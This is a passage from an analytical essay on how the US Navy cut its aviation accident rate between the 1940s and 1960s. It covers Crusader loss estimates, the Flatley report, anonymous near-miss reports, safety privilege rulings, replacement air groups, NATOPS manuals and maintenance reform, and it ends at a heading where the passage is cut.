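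The Navy's history seemed to support them. At the Battle of Midway in June 1942, Wade McClusky, leading dive bombers low on fuel, spotted a lone Japanese destroyer, followed its course and found the enemy carriers. The Navy could read the victory as proof that it should trust officers' judgment in the air. But the rest of the attack went badly, by Bohn's account. The American squadrons took off without coordination, two of the 15 flew in the wrong direction, and the torpedo bombers lost 41 of 51 aircraft without scoring a hit. About half of McClusky's own aircraft ran out of fuel on the way back.

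Bohn thinks this success helps explain why the Navy was slow to change. In 1937 Army and Navy aviators had begun to develop a stricter way of flying, with written procedures, checklists, and tables of speeds and engine settings. By 1945 both services had similar manuals. The Army's bomber commanders feared that their campaigns would fail, so they forced crews to follow the procedures. The Navy was winning and felt less need to enforce them. Bohn calls this explanation speculative, but it fits how Navy pilots behaved after the war. In 1950 a Navy magazine was still urging them to throw away their good-luck charms and use the checklist. Some had forgotten to lower their landing gear, and in one case nobody had removed the locks on the elevator controls before takeoff.

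Rubel thinks pilots found it harder to give up old skills than to learn new ones, because the old skills had marked them as good aviators. The Navy also disliked copying the Air Force after the two had just fought over the nuclear mission. Bohn gives an example of a fatal old habit from the memoir of Paul Gillcrist, a Crusader pilot. An experienced pilot habitually looked away from the landing lights at the last moment and judged the rest of the approach by watching the deck. This comes naturally and works on a runway, but at sea it can bring an aircraft in too low. One night the pilot's Crusader struck the edge of the deck and broke in two, killing him and two deck crewmen.

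Rubel's argument has two weaknesses. He says most accidents involved some crew error, but Dunn says that before the 1960s the Navy normally blamed any accident on the pilot, or perhaps the mechanic, so its records probably understate the role of bad design. By Rubel's own account, naval accident rates were also almost as bad before the Second World War, so the old culture explains why pilots and commanders put up with so many crashes better than it explains any increase that jets caused. The Air Force's stricter procedures and lower accident rate support Rubel, but it also didn't operate from carriers, which could explain some of the difference.

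### How many Crusaders crashed

Rubel uses the F-8 Crusader to show the scale of the losses. Of the 1,261 built, 1,106 were in mishaps before the type left the fleet. He concludes that 88 percent of all Crusaders built ended as "smoking holes in the ground", in the sea or in flames on a flight deck. Bohn notes that Rubel seems to assume that every mishap destroyed the aircraft, but an aircraft can have a mishap and fly again.

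Production records make that very unlikely. U.S. Naval Institute (2016) reports that 42 of the 1,261 went to France, which leaves 1,219 for the American services. The manufacturer rebuilt 448 Crusaders from 1965 on, so those had survived until then. Even if all the other 771 had crashed, at least 335 of the rebuilt ones, about three in four, would also have had to crash to reach 1,106. Combat losses make 1,106 crashes even less likely. Hush-Kit counts 57 combat losses in Vietnam, while Rubel mentions only "a handful". If 57 were lost in combat and another 1,106 crashed, only 56 American Crusaders would have survived to retirement.

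Bohn gives a better estimate, based on an unofficial list of about 900 ejections, the vast majority of them outside combat. The F-8 had one seat, so each ejection should mean one lost aircraft, and 900 is about 70 percent of all F-8s built. Even if the list includes all 57 combat losses, accidents destroyed about two-thirds of the F-8s. Counting crashes in which the pilot did not eject would raise that share.

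The two-thirds figure covers only the F-8, a notoriously difficult aircraft. Rubel says its record may have been worse than that of most other models.

### The case for accepting the losses

According to Bohn, 23 percent of the Navy's 14,000 aircraft were in an accident in fiscal 1953, and 423 aviators died. He estimates, very roughly, that a pilot who flew for 20 years at the accident rates of the time had a one-in-four chance of dying in a crash.

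Rubel nonetheless believes that the Navy "had little choice" but to keep sending jets to sea. If Soviet jet bombers had attacked before the Navy had fighters that could catch them, the sinking of one carrier could have killed more people than several years of accidents. Waiting might not have produced a safe jet, because designers were learning from each jet's faults, and buying fewer types might only have postponed the lessons. Buying several types meant that some, like the Cutlass, would fail, but it kept the Navy from depending on a single design. Rubel calls the transition "by any measure, a success", because carriers supplied effective air power in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War.

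The carriers fought well, but that does not show that the Navy had to lose so many crews during the transition. Rubel does not compare the transition with an equally fast one with better training.

Urgency was a good reason to order jets early, and perhaps to order some before testing was complete, but it was a much weaker excuse for loose training. Briefing a new pilot before a mock attack, or copying out a chief's notebook, would not have delayed any aircraft. Training every pilot on his new type of aircraft before he joined a squadron would have been harder, since it would have taken instructors and aircraft away from squadrons already stretched by the Korean War. But the Navy had sent its new pilots to shore units for that kind of training during the Second World War, and dropped the practice when that war ended.

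## Safety centers, investigation and reporting, 1950–1963

In 1950 hardly anyone in the Navy worked full-time on why its aircraft crashed. The flight safety branch in the Pentagon had six officers. In his talk at the Pritzker Military Museum and Library, Dunn said they reviewed accident reports, kept files on pilots who had had accidents, and sent out bulletins and posters. The Bureau of Aeronautics, which bought the Navy's aircraft, published safety cartoons with characters such as Dilbert and Grampaw Pettibone. But a squadron in Florida could still lose an aircraft to a cause that a squadron in California had identified a month earlier.

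### The Air Force's directorate

By the early 1950s the Air Force had a Directorate of Flight Safety Research at Norton Air Force Base in San Bernardino, California. Rubel reports that it had a staff of 525, while the Navy's first safety agency had 25. The Naval Safety Center's *Command history* gives 28 for the Navy: 11 officers, 13 enlisted men and 4 civilians. The Air Force had more aircraft, perhaps twice as many, but its safety staff was about 19 times as large.

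The directorate kept its accident records on punch cards. Clerks coded each accident's details, such as aircraft type, phase of flight and pilot experience, as numbers and punched them into a card. A machine then sorted the cards into trays by the hole in a chosen column. To find out how many inexperienced F-86 pilots had crashed on landing, a clerk sorted all the cards by aircraft, then the F-86 cards by phase of flight, then the landing cards by experience, and counted the cards for inexperienced pilots.

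When staff at Norton saw the same kind of accident in a dozen squadrons, they had reason to suspect the aircraft or the training, while a squadron commander who saw only two in a year might reasonably blame the pilots. But a count of landing accidents among inexperienced pilots meant little without a record of how much those pilots flew. The cards also held only what investigators had written down, so if the form gave the cause as "pilot error", sorting the cards could not explain why the pilot had erred.

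To get its findings to the people flying and repairing the aircraft, the directorate also published a magazine, *Flying Safety*, a review of accidents and maintenance, posters for bulletin boards, and guides for inspecting a unit's safety program. Delivery was uneven. An Air Force report from one test support unit, published by the human rights organization ICAAD among its records of nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands, describes a survey in March of that year. Officers checked the unit against the directorate's first survey guide and found nothing to correct. The directorate's first publications reached the station the day after the survey ended, although someone there had already written twice to correct the address and ask for more copies. The package held the February accident review and some posters, but no copies of *Flying Safety*.

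### The Navy's office in Norfolk

The Navy moved its safety office from the Pentagon to Norfolk, Virginia, in 1951. Dunn, who later commanded the office's successor, could not find out why it moved. On December 1 it became the Naval Aviation Safety Activity, with orders to collect, evaluate and publish information on aviation safety and to advise the heads of the Navy and the Marine Corps. Dunn thinks the move was a step in the right direction, though only in hindsight. The office was still too small, and aviators in San Diego or Jacksonville saw no reason to listen to anyone from Norfolk.

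In 1953 Captain James Flatley, a Second World War fighter ace, took charge. That July a Marine transport crashed in Florida, and he was dissatisfied with the Navy's investigation.

The aircraft was an R4Q, a twin-engine cargo plane that the Air Force flew as the C-119. It was carrying 40 midshipmen, college students in the Navy's reserve officer program, from Texas to Norfolk for the next part of their summer training. It refueled at Whiting Field, near Pensacola, and took off at about 11:15 on the night of July 17. About a minute later it flew into trees with its wings level, caught fire and hit a barn.

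Accounts of the death toll differ. Dunn said in his talk that the crash killed 45 people, 40 of the 42 midshipmen and five of the six crew. The newspaper reports collected in *July 17, USN R4Q Plane (with NROTC) Takeoff Crash/Fire, near Milton, FL* put 46 people on board and 44 dead, 39 of the 40 midshipmen and five of the six crew. They reported 41 deaths on the first day and 44 by July 26, when another midshipman died of burns.

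A Navy court of inquiry questioned survivors, appealed for eyewitnesses, heard the manufacturers' representatives and ordered laboratory tests. Three survivors said they had noticed nothing wrong until the aircraft was in the trees. The pilot, who might have known more, died six days after the crash without making a statement. The court's report went to Washington in August. According to Dunn, the official cause was "undetermined".

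Later writers have blamed the darkness, because the copilot was flying on an extremely black night with no horizon or lights ahead to show whether he was climbing. *Accident Details*, an entry in an online crash database, states as fact that disorientation occurred immediately after takeoff. A more cautious account, in the same collection as the newspaper reports, adds a possible mechanical cause. A retired Marine who knew the type said that its rapid acceleration could upset the gyroscopes, so that the instruments showed a climb while the aircraft was sinking, and that pilots later changed how they took off on instruments. Nobody established whether this happened at Whiting Field. If it did, every R4Q crew needed to know, but a finding of "undetermined" gave them no information they could use.

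### The Flatley report

Flatley investigated the crash himself, then wrote a 64-page letter to the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's top officer, that became known as the Flatley report. Rubel calls it "highly critical" and credits it with changes in organization and procedure that did much to change the culture of naval aviation.

The first result was a larger safety office. In 1953 the Navy's civilian and uniformed aviation chiefs made it a division in the Secretary of the Navy's organization and set its staff at 27. It had 56 people a year later and 88 by the time the Navy renamed it the Naval Aviation Safety Center, which happened in 1955 according to the Navy's safety magazine. In 1957 an admiral became director for the first time, and the center soon began opening its own investigations.

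Squadrons' part-time safety officers also began to receive formal training. Naval Safety Command traces this to the early 1950s, when the services worked with the University of Southern California to set up courses for safety officers. Dunn took a short one and served as a squadron safety officer. The Navy sent its officers to the university until 1965, when it opened its own school in Monterey. The other changes Rubel lists are better investigation methods, specially trained doctors, a safety magazine and firmer leadership from the top.

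Flatley's share of the credit for this is harder to judge. The university courses may have begun before he wrote. The replacement air groups, which trained crews on one type of aircraft before they joined a squadron, came five years after his letter, and Dunn traces them to a wartime practice and to another admiral's proposal in 1957. The NATOPS standard manuals came eight years after the letter. Flatley's clearest contribution was giving the Navy an office large enough to press for such changes.

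### From a report to a repair

A local board investigated an accident first and tried to name a cause. A flight surgeon, a doctor trained in aviation medicine, took part, and Dunn says that no investigation is now complete without one. The doctor could judge whether fatigue, lack of oxygen or a false sense of balance had affected the crew, and could learn from their injuries how well the escape equipment had worked. The report then went to the center in Norfolk, which by 1956 had seven departments, including crash investigation, aviation medicine, maintenance and material, records and statistics, and analysis and research. Another, the literature department, presumably wrote up the lessons for squadrons.

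One case shows the value of sending reports outside the unit. An airman reported a small flash explosion in an oxygen mask, and an officer at the Bureau of Aeronautics noticed the report and pushed for a thorough investigation. Investigators found that the same thing had happened before and been blamed on poor maintenance. The actual cause was the cockpit socket for the pilot's microphone, which a contractor had modified in a way that made it possible to connect the plug wrongly. The Navy issued a temporary fix that squadrons could make themselves while the contractor prepared a permanent one.

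Each time it happened, the unit saw only what looked like a careless mechanic. It took several reports, and an officer with access to the design, to show that the socket made the mistake easy to make.

### What "pilot error" meant

Investigators of the time also often settled on pilot error too early. Dunn quotes a saying from before the 1960s: "Nothing could be fairer than to call it pilot error." By then, psychologists working for the Army Air Forces, the Air Force's predecessor, had already shown what was wrong with that view.

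During World War II the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis looked into why pilots of certain aircraft kept raising the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the flaps. The two controls were next to each other and felt alike. Chapanis fitted a small rubber wheel to the wheel control and a flap-shaped wedge to the flap control, so pilots could tell them apart by touch.

Paul Fitts, who led psychological research at the Army Air Forces' Aero Medical Laboratory in Ohio, studied such errors with Richard Jones in *Analysis of Factors Contributing to 460 "Pilot-Error" Experiences in Operating Aircraft Controls* (1947). They asked pilots, in interviews and in writing, to describe in detail a mistake that they or someone they were watching had made with a cockpit control. They then sorted the 460 accounts by what had gone wrong.

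| Type of error | Share of the 460 accounts |
|---|---|
| Using the wrong control | 50% |
| Setting a control wrongly | 18% |
| Forgetting to use a control | 18% |
| Moving a control the wrong way | 6% |
| Moving a control by accident | 5% |
| Being unable to reach a control | 3% |

In half of the mistakes, pilots used one control in place of another. They most often confused the throttle, propeller and fuel mixture levers, which accounted for 19 percent of all the accounts. Confusing the flaps with the landing gear made up another 16 percent. Cockpit layout helps explain the lever mistakes. From left to right, the levers were throttle, propeller, mixture in the B-25 bomber; propeller, throttle, mixture in the C-47 transport; and mixture, throttle, propeller in the C-82 transport. A pilot who had flown one type for years could reach for the same place in another and get the wrong lever.

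Dunn writes that the Navy's propeller aircraft had all these controls in similar positions. Naval aircraft may have been more alike, but the accounts Fitts and Jones collected cast doubt on how easy the old way of switching types was.

Fitts and Jones concluded that practically all pilots made such errors, whatever their skill or experience, and that better design and placement of controls would prevent many of them. A companion study of 270 mistakes in reading instruments found that pilots commonly misread the altimeter, whose several pointers made it easy to be wrong by 1,000 feet.

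Their method could not show how often each error happened. The accounts came from survivors' memories, so the percentages describe the mistakes pilots remembered and were willing to admit. A mistake that usually killed the pilot would hardly appear. The two men also did not measure whether redesigned cockpits had fewer accidents. But they had shown that a board could correctly record "pilot error" and still miss something that an engineer could fix.

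Dunn says that flight surgeons and human factors specialists did not begin to change how the Navy assigned accident causes until the 1960s, more than a decade after the study.

### Anonymous reports and *Approach*

Fitts and Jones got their material by asking pilots about mistakes, separately from any accident investigation. A similar Navy practice began around 1947, when Lieutenant Commander Trygve Holl, the safety officer of a transport squadron, had the idea of letting airmen report near misses anonymously. The safety office in Norfolk adopted the idea in 1953 and called the form an "Anymouse", a pun on "anonymous". Airmen could find blank forms in ready rooms and operations offices, or write on any paper and mail it in.

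A September 1955 article, reprinted in *1955-1965*, counted over 400 reports in two years, covering 36 models of aircraft. One pilot wrote that "never before could a man admit he had a close one" without hurting his career. Of the roughly 300 reports the article sorted by subject, the largest groups were material failure and maintenance (59), takeoffs (47), communication trouble (31) and accidental operation of cockpit controls (30). Besides the faulty microphone socket, the reports led the Navy to correct an omission in a jet fighter's handbook and remove a hazard at an air station where crews ran up their engines. The Air Force and some airlines set up similar systems.

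However, only about 200 reports came in each year, while accidents destroyed 776 naval aircraft in 1954 alone. Near misses are normally much more common than crashes, so most airmen who had one probably kept it to themselves or told only their squadron. Because the reports were anonymous, investigators could not call the writer to ask about the weather or which switch he had touched. The reports were good for finding unknown hazards, but they could not show how common a hazard was.

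The Navy's safety magazine, *Approach*, printed many of these accounts. Some were comic, such as a series that retold real reports as the adventures of a conceited pilot, Lieutenant Walter Smitty, "Scourge of the Skies". Others were detailed reconstructions. In November 1955 the magazine described a 555-mile training flight that eight reservists had planned in Cougar jets. The leader had flown Cougars for 10.7 hours and had come from another squadron at short notice. He was chosen because he was qualified to fly on instruments.

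One aircraft never took off and two turned back because they were burning too much fuel. The other five ran into a thunderstorm and tried to climb over it. Near 40,000 feet the leader reduced power so that a straggler could catch up, the aircraft began to stall in the thin air, and the pilots lost formation in the cloud. One pilot died. Another tried to eject, but the seat did not fire, so he flew on without a canopy and landed on a highway. The leader also landed on a highway, a fourth pilot on top of a dam 25 feet wide, and the last at an abandoned airstrip.

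The editors followed each pilot's decisions in turn instead of naming a single cause. They could do this because the surviving pilots had volunteered their accounts. Readers could draw lessons about fuel, thunderstorms, the choice of a leader and the ejection seat.

### Safety privilege

People were less willing to volunteer information when an accident had killed someone and they might face a court-martial or a lawsuit. A mechanic who had left a bolt loose had good reason to keep quiet, and he might be the only person who knew. The services therefore held two separate inquiries. A safety investigation looked only for ways to prevent the next accident, and its members could promise witnesses confidentiality. A second inquiry gathered evidence for discipline and legal claims, and could not use what witnesses had told the first in confidence. This protection is known as safety privilege.

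The services could not keep the promise if a judge ordered them to hand over the statements. *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) raised that problem but did not settle it. In October 1948 a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people on board. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of three surviving crewmen. The Air Force refused, arguing among other things that men would be less frank in investigations if their words could end up in court. The lower courts rejected its refusal and found for the widows after it would not show the documents even to the judge.

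In March 1953 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three because of the secret equipment. The justices held that a judge should not insist on reading a document if the circumstances showed a reasonable danger that it would expose military secrets. They also noted that the Air Force had offered to let the surviving crewmen testify, which gave the widows another way to find out what had happened. They did not decide whether the need for candor alone justified withholding a report. Ordinary training crashes involved no secrets, so the ruling did little to protect the confidentiality of most safety investigations.

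*Machin v. Zuckert* (1963) concerned the candor of witnesses in accident investigations. Machin, who had survived the crash of an Air Force B-25, was suing United Aircraft, the maker of its propellers, and demanded the investigation report from Eugene Zuckert, the Secretary of the Air Force. The federal appeals court in Washington let the Air Force withhold statements private parties had made to investigators under a promise of confidentiality, conclusions based on those statements, and its own deliberations. The Air Force had to release the factual findings of mechanics who had examined the wreckage, as long as these revealed nothing confidential. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Weber Aircraft* that such confidential statements were also exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act.

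The division in *Machin* is sensible. An investigator and a plaintiff's expert will see the same thing in a cracked propeller shaft, and disclosing it won't make witnesses less frank. But a witness may have been willing to say what he did the night before the crash only because he was promised confidentiality.

### Candor against accountability

Rubel says that as the Air Force set up its large directorate, it also began punishing crews after accidents when it could show that they were at fault. In principle, this is compatible with privilege, which protects only what a man tells the safety investigators. A commander could still punish a pilot for flying under a bridge if other witnesses had seen him do it.

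The separation worked only if airmen believed in it. The same few people often had to answer questions from both inquiries, sometimes within days, and in a squadron of a few dozen officers a commander would hear a good deal informally. A pilot who had watched a friend lose his wings after an accident might not have cared which board had supplied the evidence.

The case for punishment is strongest where a crew knowingly broke a rule. The squadron habits that Dunn describes, such as diving unannounced on a new pilot, were choices, and they would have been hard to end without ever punishing them. But punishment could do little to stop a pilot from reaching for the wrong lever by mistake, and it gave him a reason to hide the mistake. The Air Force punished crews and had a lower accident rate than the Navy, but it also had a much larger safety staff and stricter procedures, so its record does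 not show that punishment helped.

The evidence that promising confidentiality made witnesses more candid is not strong either. It rests largely on what the services told the courts, and they had other reasons to withhold accident reports. No service compared what it learned from investigations with and without such a promise. The best evidence from the period is indirect. Airmen sent in hundreds of accounts once they could leave out their names.

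Secrecy could also protect the Air Force instead of the witness. In 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers in the *Reynolds* case found the accident report, which the Air Force had since declassified. The report did not describe the secret equipment, but it recorded that the Air Force had failed to install heat shields that its own technical orders required to prevent engine fires. The widows had settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of what the trial judge had awarded. Their families went back to court, arguing that the Air Force had deceived the Supreme Court, and lost. The judges thought that officials in the early 1950s could reasonably have worried about revealing how the B-29 worked.

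Safety investigators also belonged to the organization whose decisions they might have to criticize, a problem that outlasted the 1950s. *Flying Safety*, a 1996 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports a former Air Force safety official's charge that a lack of independence and expertise had compromised as many as 30 crash investigations. Flatley was able to challenge the R4Q findings because he worked outside the command that investigated the crash and could write directly to the head of the Navy.

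## Standard training, manuals and maintenance, 1954–1965

In the late 1950s the Navy's two fleets both flew the A-4 Skyhawk, a small attack jet, but East Coast pilots landed it on carriers with the speed brakes in and West Coast pilots with them out. Speed brakes are panels that swing out from the fuselage to add drag. Approaching with them out burns more fuel because the pilot needs more power to hold his speed, but it means the engine is already turning fast if he has to go around again. In his talk at the Pritzker Military Museum and Library, Dunn said that the vice admiral who oversaw naval aviation at the Pentagon asked why the coasts differed, and that this "little question" started the move toward standardization.

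Dunn called the story "perhaps apocryphal" in his 2011 article, and he placed it at different points in his two accounts. In the talk, the question led to the replacement air groups, which the Navy approved in 1958, and in the article it came just before the NATOPS manuals of 1961. But the fleets and the training command certainly did things differently, and some of the differences mattered more than speed brakes. For example, Navy pilots disagreed about how to recover a Cutlass that had stalled and begun to tumble, so some may have been learning a worse method than others.

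### Training before the squadron

The Navy had already set up several schools to fill the gaps. In May 1952 the Pacific Fleet opened a gunnery unit at El Centro, California. At Moffett Field, near San Francisco, another unit prepared squadrons for new jets in a course nicknamed "Cougar College". Each squadron about to change aircraft sent four pilots, who flew 40 hours, and later it also sent a few mechanics. The squadron then built its own training around them.

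In April 1955 the Navy opened a jet school at Olathe, Kansas, for officers returning from desk jobs and for propeller pilots moving to jets. Many of the senior men had been flying a small twin-engine Beechcraft for four hours a month. The Navy then expected them to master a jet and lead other pilots in it.

These schools reached only some pilots. In December 1957 Vice Admiral Robert Goldthwaite, who ran the Navy's flight training, wrote to the Pentagon about the Air Force's "Century Series", the F-100 and the fighters that followed it. The Air Force had introduced them with carefully organized training. The Navy had let pilots learn its new jets with little supervision, and its experience had been much worse. Dunn thinks the letter may have prompted the Navy to create permanent replacement air groups. The Chief of Naval Operations approved one on each coast on March 10, 1958, according to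 the U.S. Navy's official chronology. The Navy converted two ordinary carrier air groups, one with its headquarters at Cecil Field, Florida, and the other at Miramar, California.

A pilot went through the replacement air group, or RAG, in a fixed order:

1. **Instrument school.** He practiced flying without a visible horizon, in a two-seat aircraft, and took written examinations. Before 1950 only specially trained naval aviators had qualified to fly on instruments. The Navy had told all of them to do so by the middle of 1952.
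2. **Ground school.** He learned the procedures for his new aircraft in a classroom.
3. **Simulator.** He practiced them in a cockpit on the ground.
4. **Familiarization flight.** He flew the aircraft itself, on a carefully planned flight, with a second person aboard if the type had a two-seat version.

Many fleet jets had only one seat, so a pilot might still be alone on his first flight. But he had practiced the procedures and somebody had planned the flight, neither of which was true of Dunn's first flight in a squadron. The RAGs also took over gunnery training from El Centro and taught mechanics, who had previously learned on the job, about the particular aircraft they would repair.

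The Link Trainer, a small box that simulated instrument flying, dated from the 1930s. Simulators cost less to use than aircraft, and instructors could grade pilots more accurately in them. Dunn says the consensus is that simulators are good for introducing pilots to an aircraft and for instrument checks, but cannot replace flying. They do not reproduce an aircraft's handling well enough to teach a pilot the feel of it. Pilots also measured their experience in flight hours, and simulator time did not count. Dunn thinks simulators clearly improved safety, but says nobody has been able to determine by how much.

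In August 1959 the Navy's safety magazine compared RAG graduates with squadron-trained pilots in six jet types over the RAG program's first year. Graduates made up 28 percent of the pilots. One in 24 graduates had an accident in which the pilot's actions played a part, compared with one in nine squadron-trained pilots. At those rates, 100 pilots in the same mix would have had about nine such accidents. If the squadron-trained pilots had matched the graduates' rate, the total would have been about four.

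The comparison counts pilots, not the hours they flew, which could exaggerate the benefit. Some graduates must have joined their squadrons partway through the year. If graduates averaged half as many hours as the other pilots, the fair comparison would be closer to 1 in 12 against 1 in 9. But the graduates were also newer to their aircraft, and newcomers usually have more accidents. I expect these biases to cancel only partly. The magazine's other figure, about $40 million already saved by the program, is even harder to check.

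The RAGs also changed how squadrons replaced their people. Squadrons had traditionally lost many experienced pilots after each cruise and rebuilt with new arrivals, and the results depended on the commander. Under a policy called "level readiness", a squadron would instead lose one experienced pilot every two months, even at sea, and receive a trained replacement of similar rank. The Atlantic Fleet adopted the policy and the Pacific Fleet did not. Commanders complained about losing good pilots mid-cruise in exchange for men they did not know, and the Navy later let squadrons prepare for a cruise with everyone on board. In either fleet, the RAG could still replace a pilot lost in an accident or in combat with one who already knew the aircraft.

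### One type at one base

Until 1958 the Navy tried to keep all the squadrons of a carrier's air group at the same air station, so that the group commander could control them. An air group might fly Cougars, Panthers, Furies and Skyraiders, and its station then needed simulators, test equipment, spare parts and specialist mechanics for all four. Nine stations supported carrier squadrons in this way, four on the West Coast and five on the East. Pilots often had to travel elsewhere for instrument training.

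Along with setting up the RAGs, the Navy based all of each coast's aircraft of a given type at a single station. In a simplified case, four stations that each host the same four types need 16 sets of test benches and spares, but only four sets if each station takes one type, and each set can be better stocked. One good simulator can also serve every squadron that flies the aircraft. Pilots who flew the same type met every day in classrooms and at the officers' club and swapped ideas about tactics.

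The squadrons of an air group now lived apart between cruises, but they had not always been close when they lived together. About six weeks into Dunn's first cruise, the air group commander walked into the squadron's ready room, looked around and left, and nobody recognized him.

### NATOPS

Once the RAGs were teaching every new pilot, deciding what to teach became urgent. At first the commander or operations officer of each RAG squadron decided, as in the fleet. When the RAGs on the two coasts compared what they taught, they found differences.

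Vice Admiral Robert Pirie, the Pentagon's head of naval aviation, decided that there had to be one best way to carry out each procedure. He gave the job of choosing it to lieutenants and lieutenant commanders who were flying the aircraft in the fleet, rather than to the experienced aviators on his own staff. According to the *T-34C Aircraft Systems Familiarization Workbook*, a Navy training text, the Navy officially began the program, Naval Air Training and Operating Procedures Standardization, on May 8, 1961, to reduce accidents and increase combat readiness.

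Each manual covered one type of aircraft in eight chapters, including chapters on shore-based, carrier-based and emergency procedures. The squadrons and the fleets had to agree on the manual, then the wing commanders and the commanders of each fleet's aircraft had to agree to it before Pirie signed it. The first manual was for an antisubmarine helicopter, and within a year the Navy had manuals for 47 types of aircraft.

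At first the manuals did not cover everything a pilot needed. An older flight handbook explained the aircraft's systems, and a separate series of publications covered tactics. In December 1963 the Navy combined the handbook and procedures in one volume for the two-seat Cougar, and later did the same for other aircraft. The blue-covered volumes grew so thick that pilots called them "blue sleeping pills".

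Each manual's introduction invited anyone who used it to propose changes. The Navy reviewed every proposal and held regular conferences to revise the text. A pilot who found a better way to fly an approach could therefore get it to every squadron with that aircraft, when previously it might have reached only his friends. Squadrons also had a reason to accept the manuals, because fleet pilots had written them.

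Evaluators visited squadrons to check that crews followed normal and emergency procedures and understood their aircraft's systems. Rubel notes that the replacement squadrons also came to evaluate the flying and maintenance of the fleet squadrons based with them. These evaluations broke sharply with the belief that a pilot who had earned his wings was qualified for life. Squadrons had long had their own written procedures, at least partly because inspectors looked for them.

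NATOPS left pilots some freedom. It specified how to start, fly and land the aircraft and what to do when something broke, but not how to fight with it. Today's manuals also carry a letter reminding crews that the manual is no substitute for sound judgment, and that they may need to depart from its procedures when several things fail at once or the weather is bad.

Smaller services also lacked standard procedures. The Coast Guard's varied between aircraft and between air stations until 1962, when it issued its first standardization manual, for the HU-16 Albatross flying boat, according to the Coast Guard Aviation Association's *1962*. Its accident rate had still been lower than one might expect, because its aircraft were fairly simple. The Navy's propeller squadrons had managed with loose procedures for a similar reason.

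### The objection to "the one best way"

Many naval aviators disliked the idea of standard procedures. In August 1961, *Naval Aviation News* reported their worry that such procedures might reduce accidents but would take away a pilot's ability "to think on his feet" in emergencies and in combat. A reviewer of Dunn's book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* describes aviators as people who value initiative and chafe at management, especially by someone at a desk thousands of miles away. The objection also had a serious military basis, since Navy officers at sea had always had to make decisions alone and an enemy can exploit predictable pilots.

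The magazine replied that experience in other fields had proved the fear unfounded. This was a weak answer, because it named no field and few other fields involve combat. The Navy's safety magazine gave a better answer the same month, saying that the users had written the manuals and would keep changing them, so a good new idea would spread quickly.

I think the best argument for standardization is that a pilot whose aircraft has begun to tumble has only a few seconds, and is unlikely to invent the right recovery in that time. If he already knows it, he can concentrate on whatever is unusual about his situation. Initiative matters much more where nobody can write down the answer in advance, as in a dogfight, and NATOPS did not restrict it there.

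Later experience mostly supports this. Dunn, who led a squadron over North Vietnam, finds it hard to detect any loss of initiative in individuals or squadrons. He is hardly a neutral judge, and nobody measured initiative before and after 1961. But the Navy's best-known effort to improve its dogfighting, the Topgun school, came out of the new system. It was founded in 1969 inside the replacement squadron for Phantom fighters at Miramar, and Navy fighter crews did much better against North Vietnamese pilots afterward. They had struggled earlier in the war because they had too little training in air combat, which a looser landing procedure would not have fixed.

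### The Air Force and Strategic Air Command

The Air Force had been checking its crews this way for years through its "Stan/Eval" (standardization and evaluation) program, which sent examiners to test whether crews followed prescribed procedures. The Navy's first evaluators took the Air Force's course and adapted the method for the Navy. Dunn finds this remarkable, given the Navy's dislike of copying the Air Force. In *Gear Up, Mishaps Down*, the book behind his museum talk, Dunn (2017) counts a willingness to learn from other organizations among the reasons the Navy's record improved.

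Strategic Air Command, which flew the Air Force's nuclear bombers, went furthest. General Curtis LeMay took it over in October 1948. He had enforced strict procedures on bomber crews during the Second World War. In January 1949 he ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, at night and from high altitude, and no crew carried it out as planned. LeMay then made crews fly by common procedures, with a checklist for each man's job, and had expert crews test the others. The best crews won temporary promotions, which they could lose if their performance slipped. LeMay's main aim was to hit targets, but a crew that follows a checklist is also less likely to take off with a control locked.

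It is harder to say how many accidents this prevented. The Air Force's lower overall accident rate is consistent with standardization working, but bombers fly long missions with few landings per flight hour, so Strategic Air Command would have had a fairly low rate even with ordinary discipline. The Navy's comparison of its own pilots in 1959 is better evidence because both groups flew the same types of jet.

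### Choosing commanders

The RAGs and NATOPS depended on commanders who would accept other people's standards, and a manual did little good in a squadron whose commander ignored it. On April 13, 1957, the Navy moved the assignment of aviation officers from the Pentagon's naval aviation office, which had handled it since 1943, to the Bureau of Naval Personnel. This made it harder for an aviator to get command of a squadron through friends. Dunn says, without giving figures, that an occasional misfit still got a command, but that commanders became better qualified and the rest of the squadron improved with them.

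### Maintenance

Dunn said in his talk that the Navy had a comprehensive maintenance program and trained maintenance officers by 1959. *The Right Thing for Naval Aviation* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1973) gives a more detailed history, in which the change was slower and only began in 1959.

Until then each major fleet commander had issued his own maintenance rules. The Bureau of Aeronautics proposed a standard program in 1955, but the fleet commanders rejected it. In 1959 the Chief of Naval Operations ordered the bureau to draw up a plan, and the Navy abolished the shore units that had shared repair work with squadrons. Both the squadrons and the shore units were supposed to repair whatever parts they could, and either could send a broken part to a depot, with little or no monitoring.

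Pressure from outside finished the job. In 1962–63 the Defense Department ordered the Navy to evaluate the Air Force's maintenance system, which put aircraft and mechanics under one commander and the flying under another. Navy officers objected that a squadron might have to leave for a carrier at short notice, so its commander needed his own mechanics. In March 1964, with the Air Force system about to arrive anyway, 40 experienced officers and chiefs met in Norfolk to design a Navy one. Their work became the Naval Aviation Maintenance Program. From 1965 it divided the work among three levels:

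| Level | Where | Main work | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizational | Squadron | Servicing, inspections, replacing parts | 12 aircraft, about 250 people |
| Intermediate | Air station or carrier | Repairing and testing engines, radios and other parts | 250–300 aircraft, about 700 people at a large station |
| Depot | Repair facility ashore | Major repairs and overhaul | About 3,500 civilians |

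*Figures from the U.S. Naval Institute article, for the early 1970s.*

A squadron mechanic could now replace a faulty radio with a working one and send the faulty one to a shop with the right test equipment. In 1962, air stations and carriers repaired about 35 percent of removed parts. By the early 1970s they repaired more than 70 percent, even though the number of removed parts had nearly quadrupled.

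The Navy did not create a career path for maintenance officers until 1968. Before that, a squadron's maintenance officer was usually a pilot who happened to be interested or senior enough. In 1973, only 308 of the 503 posts had a qualified officer. One reason was that pilots who moved to the new career path lost their flight pay, while those who became aeronautical engineering officers kept it.

Standard maintenance did not get rid of mistakes. In fiscal 1971 maintenance errors destroyed 22 naval aircraft, badly damaged 34 more and killed three people. The Navy recorded 1,306 such errors that year, and the article estimates that 80 to 90 percent were never recorded.

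### The fall of 1958–1963

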